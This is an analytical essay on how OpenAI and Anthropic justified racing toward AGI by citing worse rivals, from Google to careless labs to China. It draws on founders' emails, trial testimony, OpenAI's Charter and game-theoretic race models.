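# The rival that must not win: how OpenAI and Anthropic moved from Google to careless labs to China

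## The argument that someone worse would build it first

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence, the kind behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both have warned that the technology could do enormous harm, and both have given much the same reason for building it anyway, that if they don't, someone worse will. In 2015 that someone was Google. From about 2018 it was any developer who took too little care over safety, and since 2024 it has mostly been authoritarian states, above all China.

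### The companies and their vocabulary

DeepMind is the oldest of the three laboratories. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders set it up in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. It is now called Google DeepMind, and Hassabis runs it.

OpenAI followed as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and reported $1 billion in pledges. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, and by May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

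Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers, as Dubach recounts in *Two Anthropics*. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of that team had led the training of GPT-3, which the company calls arguably the first modern large language model. So the people who wanted a more careful lab had already done much to start the competition they worried about.

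All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The definition varies by author. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 of "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as matching the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a much higher standard. Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI".

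A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Staying at the frontier takes compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run models. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders found that models improve by a predictable amount as they are made larger and trained on more data, a pattern they called scaling laws. According to Anthropic, the compute going into the largest models had by then been growing about tenfold a year.

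The need for compute also limits who can take part. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that an academic laboratory had once been able to compete with Google, because Google's bigger clusters let it run more experiments but not larger ones. Then researchers learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster grew ten to a hundred times. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI (2024) published both emails. Few organizations can afford hardware on this scale, and governments can withhold it. That is the idea behind US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

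### Three premises and a conclusion

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We would do it better than the likely alternative.
4. So we should build it.

The clearest version of the argument from either company is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic admits that it is in a "peculiar position" because it is developing what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It defends this as "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Altman had made the same argument in a May 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the other developer.

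The argument's first premise is that someone will build the technology anyway. If that is false, the choice is between a careful builder and no builder, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the careful builder. The premise is also hard to test, because each company that acts on it brings in more money and researchers, which makes the premise more likely to be true.

The second premise can hold because of the power a rival would gain or because of the accidents it might cause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". The reasoning is that AGI could automate most labour, that large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technical progress, and that superiority in both would lead to military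 superiority. Without such an advantage, they point out, the losers can catch up in time, so coming second is much less bad. But even a developer that doesn't want to dominate anyone could release a system that nobody can control. People who fear a careless laboratory are worried about such accidents, while people who fear an authoritarian state mostly worry about what it would do with a system that works as intended.

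The third premise requires a company to show only that it is safer than the next in line, so the worse the rival looks, the less the company has to prove about itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between a country racing out of self-interest, to protect its own security, and one racing on moral grounds, which requires that its victory be much better for the world than its rival's. OpenAI and Anthropic claim to act for humanity, which commits them to the moral version, the harder one to defend.

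Some made-up numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of going well if the rival builds it first and a 90% chance if the newcomer does, and the newcomer has one chance in four of getting there first. Joining the race then lifts the overall chance from 70% to 75%. But if joining also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry costs more than five percentage points, the world was safer without the newcomer. In general, joining helps only if

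*w* × (*u* − *r*) > *c*,

where *w* is the newcomer's chance of being first, *u* and *r* are the chances of a good outcome under the newcomer and under the rival, and *c* is the safety that everyone loses to the extra haste. The three premises are about *r* and *u*. None of them mentions *c*.

Much of the dispute is over how large *c* might be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper sets out, and then rejects, the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a side that races alone scores 4 and the other scores 0. If neither races, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. Each side scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. The paper argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, the rival's speed depends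 partly on what the company does, though the first premise treats it as fixed.

Amodei accepts part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful careful company pushes its competitors to copy its safety practices. He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that the approach works better when the careful company is ahead, though being ahead "also accelerates the field". As evidence that it works, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei has a strong interest in believing it, and his evidence doesn't show whether the gain outweighs the acceleration.

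The second premise also assumes that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) identifies this as the unstated belief behind national races and argues that it is probably false. If nobody can control AGI, it matters much less who builds it. A frightening enough rival can also make people stop asking whether they could control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the inequality, almost any *u* passes once *r* looks low enough.

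Anthropic has one justification that does not depend on a rival. In 2023 it argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers who want to study them need frontier models. This is a reason to have such models, but it does not obviously justify being first to the next one.

### What changes when the rival changes

The first premise is not about anyone in particular. The second and third are incomplete until someone specifies the likely alternative, and what a company ought to do depends heavily on who that is.

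If the alternative is one company, the natural remedy is to start another that hires the researchers the first would have hired and tries to build the technology sooner. Governments have little part in this. If the alternative is any careless developer, winning once is not enough, because another could cause the same accident a year later. It then makes sense for a company to want common rules that bind every developer, including itself. In the inequality, such rules both raise *r* and lower *c*.

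American law does not bind a rival country, so a rule that slows only American laboratories can seem to help the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw two priorities from the racing view: avoid anything that slows your own development, and slow your competitor's. For the first, they cite OpenAI's argument that certain regulations, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material, would damage American prospects against China. Export controls serve the second priority by slowing the competitor.

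None of this strictly follows, since a person can fear China and still want safety rules at home. In another 2026 essay, Amodei lists transparency laws and chip export controls together as things that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had been asking for.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most of the private evidence is public only because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission. The founders' emails are the best guide to what they told one another at the time, and they had little reason to expect strangers to read them. But Altman may still have shaped his May 2015 email to appeal to Musk, a very rich man he wanted to recruit.

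OpenAI also selected the emails it published to show that Musk himself had wanted much more money and a profit-making structure. It released a first batch in March 2024, in response to the lawsuit (Fortune, 2024), and a second in December 2024 with passages redacted. The founders' remarks about Google or China are mostly incidental to that dispute, which makes them somewhat more believable, but readers should not assume that the published emails are the whole correspondence. Press accounts need checking too. Tom's Hardware attributes a line about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" to Musk, but it comes from an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk in September 2017, describing his fear and saying they shared it.

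Much later, at the trial in spring 2026, Altman told the jury that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", and gave this as part of the reason for starting OpenAI. That may well be true, but it also helped his defence, since he accused Musk, the plaintiff, of having sought control. The judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors believed, and *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that two weeks of evidence had produced no conclusive document. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. As Michigan Public (2026) noted, this sidestepped the central questions of his case, so the verdict does not establish what the founders had meant.

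Charters and similar public commitments are weak evidence of motive, but a reader can compare them with what the company did afterwards. Essays by chief executives explain the reasoning at length, but often in hindsight. Amodei's account of why he founded Anthropic, for example, dates from November 2026, in an essay that also asks for legislation. Companies write policy submissions to get something from a government, so the submissions show clearly what a company asked for but are poor evidence of what it feared most.

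Public texts can change too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's launch announcement on the day it was published, and in that copy AI is to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the version most people will find, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely". Somebody may have edited it later, or two versions may have gone out.

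A larger difficulty is that the early evidence is mostly private, while the later evidence is mostly public. OpenAI's launch announcement names no rival, although Altman had named Google to Musk seven months before. In July 2017 Musk forwarded the other founders an article on China's AI plans with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and Brockman agreed. Between the emails of 2015 and the policy papers of 2025, the main rival seems to change from Google to China, but part of that change may reflect the difference between what people write to a colleague and what they write to Washington. Some of the later evidence is also private. Fortune (2026) quotes texts between Altman and Musk from February 2023, in which Musk defends his attacks on OpenAI because "the fate of civilization is at stake". The lawsuit was not about the emails of Anthropic's founders, so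 almost all the evidence on Anthropic is what the company chose to make public.

OpenAI publicly named no rival in 2015, but in its December 2024 post it said it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The 2015 and 2024 texts were both written for general readers, so a change of audience cannot explain the shift. The fears about different rivals also overlapped. Sutskever was already worrying in January 2016 about "someone unscrupulous" building an unsafe AI, and OpenAI's 2018 charter turned the concern about careless projects into a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to AGI first. The table lists some of these overlaps with their dates.

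| Date | Google | Careless labs | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Altman's and Musk's private emails | Sutskever's email on "someone unscrupulous" | |
| 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman's email on an "AGI dictatorship" | | Musk's email on China, published by OpenAI |
| 2018 | | OpenAI's charter | |
| March 2023 | | Anthropic on races between "corporations or nations" | The same passage, through the word "nations" |
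| 2024–2025 | | | Altman and Amodei on democracies getting AGI first, as cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
| January 2026 | | Anthropic on "developers less focused on safety" | |
| November 2026 | | Amodei on defending against AI "built carelessly" | Amodei: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" |

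## 2015 to 2017: Google as the company that must not win

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could get many of the top 50 or so researchers to join. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". Both messages are in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a copy of the court documents published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails.

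Altman didn't explain why Google would be a bad winner. Musk's reasons appear in his emails over the following year and in what he told a jury in 2026.

### Why Google

Musk testified that he wanted OpenAI to balance Google, which he said had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He exaggerated, but the gap was very large. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other big AI group, had around 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600.

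OpenAI was just as far behind Google in money. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had since hired for Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million on operations in 2016, not counting compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earned about $20 billion that year and could easily afford it. Fortune reported that, by OpenAI's own account, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else as a non-profit.

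Musk also thought DeepMind might win soon. In February 2016 he said it probably had a more than 10% chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years. He added that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, so he may have deliberately set the figure high.

Two days later Brockman asked him how much to offer two recruits. Musk replied that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress". If DeepMind won, he wrote, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had used similar words before the lab existed, in a November 2015 email where he proposed calling it "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The email is one of the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*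 (2026). He did not point in either message to anything DeepMind had said or done that showed such a philosophy.

The worry about Google winning rested on the belief that whoever built AGI first could keep everyone else from catching up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the jury that the first company to build AGI "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would grow.

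Musk also objected to the views of Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans, and that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk had told this story before, and repeating it suited his case. If it is roughly accurate, though, he feared Google for two different reasons. He thought Hassabis might have too much control over AGI, and that Page might not mind if nobody controlled it. The second fear is about carelessness and applies to any developer who shares Page's attitude.

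### What OpenAI told the public

The launch statement of 11 December 2015 does not name Google or DeepMind. OpenAI mentioned that Brockman had come from the payments company Stripe, but described Sutskever only as "one of the world experts in machine learning". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported that he had come from Google. OpenAI came closest to describing a rival when it said that the world would need a leading institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

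The drafts were slightly more direct about concentrated power. Three days before the launch, Musk's version had a line about making sure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated", and Altman's said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published text leaves out these warnings and says that AI should be broadly and evenly distributed.

Recruitment probably explains most of this. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". He may well have meant it, but he also called it the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wrote more bluntly that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Much of that talent worked at Google. Within weeks Brockman was trying to hire Ian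 Goodfellow, whom he considered the best person at Google Brain, and a public attack on Goodfellow's employer was unlikely to help.

In private, Altman and Musk treated other AI organizations as rivals. On the morning of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab. That afternoon, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well".

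The word "safely" no longer appears on OpenAI's page, but the day after the launch, MIT Technology Review quoted the website with the word in place, so OpenAI almost certainly removed it later.

### Matching Google

If the danger is that one company builds advanced AI first, the obvious response is to hire its researchers and outspend it, or at least appear able to. Brockman's draft announcement gave a funding figure of $100 million. Musk wanted $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI announced the $1 billion but said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

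Money could make OpenAI competitive, but its founders wanted to counter concentrated power through openness. In March 2016, Brockman explained the idea to Musk while preparing answers for a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check".

This doesn't fit well with the fear of DeepMind, which was based on the assumption that the first to build AGI would get very far ahead. A balance among many similar AIs is possible only if nobody does. If the fear was right, publishing research would not protect anyone, and OpenAI would have to win the race itself. But it mattered much less whether Google came first if a balance was realistic.

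Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, somebody emailed Musk to argue that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever largely conceded the point for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody else has time to respond. As AI came closer, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI had just publicly promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, but its leaders already privately regarded the publishing as temporary and only the promise of wide benefit as permanent.

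The founders had started OpenAI so that nobody would get too far ahead, but by July 2017 they were looking for a way to do it themselves. Sutskever listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. He thought one chip design would put it on "an almost equal footing with Google on compute", and exclusive access to the designs of a start-up called Cerebras would put it "far ahead of the competition". Musk seems to have seen the goal the same way. When he left in 2018, he told the staff he was unhappy with their progress in overtaking DeepMind, according to testimony by an employee, Joshua Achiam, reported in Local News Matters.

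The fear of Google also weakened support for the non-profit form. OpenAI dates its change of mind to early 2017, when it realised that it would need billions of dollars for compute. A trial exhibit shows that Musk had doubts earlier and for a different reason. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that setting up OpenAI as a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because "Sense of urgency is not as high". Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reported his testimony that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to, for the benefit of all humanity. Both can be true, but a year of watching DeepMind seems to have made him regret the choice.

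Governments had very little role in this. OpenAI's launch statement contains no request to them. Altman did promise in his first email to "aggressively support all regulation", and in June 2015 he and Musk discussed a public letter on the subject, but Altman wanted to get the lab going before releasing it. Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The founders were not against regulation, but their plan didn't depend on it, since anyone with enough money can start a second laboratory without asking a government for anything.

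### The "AGI dictatorship" email

In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

A week later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design one in which nobody could.

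The words "if you chose to" matter because Sutskever and Brockman objected to any single person being in control of AGI, whatever that person intended. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they didn't accuse him of lying. They thought that as the company got close to AGI he would decide to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". The same objection applies to Hassabis or anyone else, though Google was the obvious example of the danger in 2017 because it was ahead. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

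Musk himself had stated this principle before they used it against him. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why its founders had created OpenAI. In August 2017 his aide Shivon Zilis wrote in her notes of a talk with Brockman and Sutskever that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They were much more flexible about money. The division of shares they proposed in September, another of the exhibits listed by The Verge, gave Musk 51.2% and each of the other three founders about 11%.

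They admitted in the email that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. I would not expect people to volunteer that if they were only posturing.

Altman stated the same principle to the jury in 2026, adding that it held "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died. Musk said he might pass it on to his children (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman also testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his power (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's side also used the principle against Altman, accusing him of wanting control for himself.

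The principle sets a demanding standard for OpenAI too. If nobody should control AGI alone, a company has to show that its own structure would stop its own leaders from taking sole control, even if its intentions are better than Google's. A company with an overwhelming lead in hardware would have a lot to prove. Musk didn't address this argument. He replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough", and stopped funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

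### Whether OpenAI started the race it feared

The obvious objection to the plan is that a second contender creates a race. Without a serious rival, DeepMind could have slowed down near the end to work on safety, but with OpenAI chasing it, slowing down would risk its lead.

The founders answered that the race had already begun. Altman thought that nobody could stop AI, and Musk thought that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress" with or without them. But Altman's claim was that AI would arrive, while the objection is about how fast and how carefully it would be built. Even if AI was inevitable, competition between two laboratories could make it arrive years sooner.

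Some of that pressure appears in the emails almost at once. The bidding for researchers began on launch day, and two months later Musk was asking for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He also testified that Page never spoke to him again after he hired Sutskever, which left him with one less way to influence Google. In January 2018, Karpathy told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

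Musk now more or less accepts the objection. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that this had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He gave Anthropic's split from OpenAI as an example of what he had failed to foresee. He had lost his lawsuit two months earlier, so he had a strong motive to disparage OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision to back it.

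Brockman at least saw the danger of a race at the time. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI should make clear that it was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He did not say at what point OpenAI would drop out of the race, a gap that OpenAI tried to fill with its Charter that April.

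## 2017 to 2020: from one company to any careless project

OpenAI published its Charter, a single page of principles, in April 2018, two months after Musk resigned as co-chair. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real* (2018), dated 10 April, described the company as "all-in on AGI". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. In 2015 Altman had wanted "someone other than Google" to get there first, but under the Charter OpenAI could succeed even if Google did.

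### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

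That is a high bar. Even Musk, who was worried about DeepMind in February 2016, thought its chance of success within two or three years would likely pass 10% but might not pass 50%.

The conditions covered only how a project behaved and how close it was to AGI. They did not exclude anyone for being a big company, seeking profit or being foreign, and a "project" could belong to a government. Google could qualify, and in early 2018 it was probably the leading candidate, since Musk had told the other founders on 31 January that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", in an email that OpenAI later published. OpenAI had been set up to beat Google, but it had now promised to help Google if Musk was right and DeepMind turned out to be careful.

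OpenAI had also left itself plenty of room to refuse to help a competitor. It did not define "value-aligned" or explain whose values it had in mind. The Charter promised elsewhere to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so anyone who still feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis could argue that Google's DeepMind did not qualify. OpenAI named no outside judge, so its own leaders would decide whether their closest competitor deserved help, when they had the most to lose by agreeing.

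The promise also doesn't cover the rival that OpenAI had most reason to fear. If a careless laboratory were eighteen months from AGI and OpenAI were two years away, OpenAI would be free to keep racing, though a rushed finish would be most dangerous in that situation. Helping the careless laboratory might well be worse than racing it. But OpenAI offered no other plan for that case, such as going to a government, and the Charter contains no request to governments.

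The promise also did not require OpenAI to slow down in the meantime. Under the heading "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". There is some logic to this, since a laboratory that is far behind gives up little by leaving the race and has less to offer the leader. But the resulting policy was to go as fast as possible until a careful project was nearly finished, and each laboratory that does this makes it harder for the others to be careful.

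OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it said publicly that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. Sutskever had privately conceded the same to Musk two years earlier. This fits a fear of careless developers, who could use published methods as easily as anyone else.

The fear of Google continued after the Charter appeared. In December 2018 Musk, by then outside the company, said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". But nine days earlier Altman had mentioned to Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft", so OpenAI had been a Google customer while competing with it.

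When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it gave investors a new version of the promise, saying it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors then received less or nothing. Warning investors that they might lose their returns makes the promise more believable. But being "willing to merge" is weaker than a commitment to stop competing, and a merger could leave OpenAI's leaders with a share of control that they would not get by helping another organization.

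For years, OpenAI cited the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, alongside the cap on shareholders' returns, as a way to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Altman published five new principles that left it out, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). The 2018 Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or only stopped repeating it.

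### How hostility makes a race less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper, models a race to build the first powerful AI. It helps to explain why it matters whether a laboratory fears one particular rival or only careless ones. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

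In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small.

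Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

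Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so each bit of extra chance is worth the difference, *s* × *e*. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

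*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

with a maximum of 1.

For two teams with *μ* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 1 if enmity is 0.5, and both teams take every precaution. If enmity is 1, it gives *s* = 0.5, which is an even chance of disaster. The technology and the teams' skills are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much each team minds the other winning.

The calculation is different if everyone can see everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*, so the best it can get from winning is just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if the first number is bigger, which means only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. So the leader can afford

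*s* = *Δ* / *e*,

again up to 1, without giving the second team a reason to gamble. A leader who is 0.25 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.25 when enmity is 1, but can be completely safe when enmity is also 0.25. A bigger lead buys more safety and more hostility uses it up, a relationship that became important in 2026, when Americans argued over how to spend their lead over China.

The paper also covers a case in which each team knows only its own capability. Putting *μ* = 1 into the formulas for all three cases gives these chances of disaster:

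| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the risk here, but surprisingly, so does more information. Two moderately hostile teams run no risk if they know nothing, but a 42% risk if they can see each other's strength, because they will sometimes find that they are nearly level.

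Enmity in this model measures only how much a team would dislike a rival's *safe* victory. The fear that Hassabis would become a dictator counts as high enmity, since a dictator's AI could work perfectly and still be a catastrophe for everyone else. Someone who fears only accidents has no enmity. Brockman expressed something close to this view in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was preferable to dying in a nuclear war. In the model, it means that *e* is less than 1, because losing to a rival is better than a disaster. The promise in the Charter goes further and amounts to setting *e* to zero for any project that OpenAI judges careful and well-intentioned.

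The promise would also reduce the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to do this was to encourage groups to merge. In their model, with *μ* = 1, full enmity and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capabilities, going from three teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from two in three to one in two. But OpenAI could keep its promise only if it knew who was close to AGI, and in the model such knowledge usually makes a hostile race more dangerous.

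The model assumes that all teams respond to incentives in the same way, so it leaves out teams that are simply careless, which matter a great deal to OpenAI's argument. Suppose a team with no enmity would build AGI with a safety level of 0.9 but believes its rival would manage only 0.5. Winning is then worth 0.4 to the team purely because its own AI would be safer, which gives it as much reason to race as an enmity of about 0.44 towards an equally careful rival. If the rival believes the same thing in reverse, both will race even though both mean well. Moving from a fear of Google to a fear of carelessness therefore calms the race only if laboratories can recognise one another's carefulness, and people who leave one company to start a safer one are unlikely to think highly of the safety of the company they left.

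### Safety as a problem for the whole industry

OpenAI researchers took up this problem a year after the Charter. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition can make AI companies invest less in safety than the companies would prefer. In their account, any competitor, including OpenAI, might cut corners under pressure, and they did not accuse any company of being careless.

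Askell and colleagues began by asking why the pressure to be first doesn't ruin other industries. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't generally race to sell untested medicines. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. All three work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. If progress is very fast, a lawsuit or fine may come too late to matter.

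They noted that in a bad enough race, the winner might release a system it considered worse than building nothing at all, because it believed the next company's would be even worse. This is the most extreme form of the argument about a worse rival.

To find out when companies would hold back, the paper treats the choice as a game with two players. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance, in its view, that the other company will cooperate. It should cooperate if

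*p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Here *A* is what a company gets if both cooperate, *B* is what it gets if it is careful while the other cuts corners, *C* is what it gets if it cuts corners while the other is careful, and *D* is what it gets if both cut corners. Cooperation becomes more likely as *p*, *A* and *B* rise and as *C* and *D* fall. Askell and colleagues wanted to influence these five factors.

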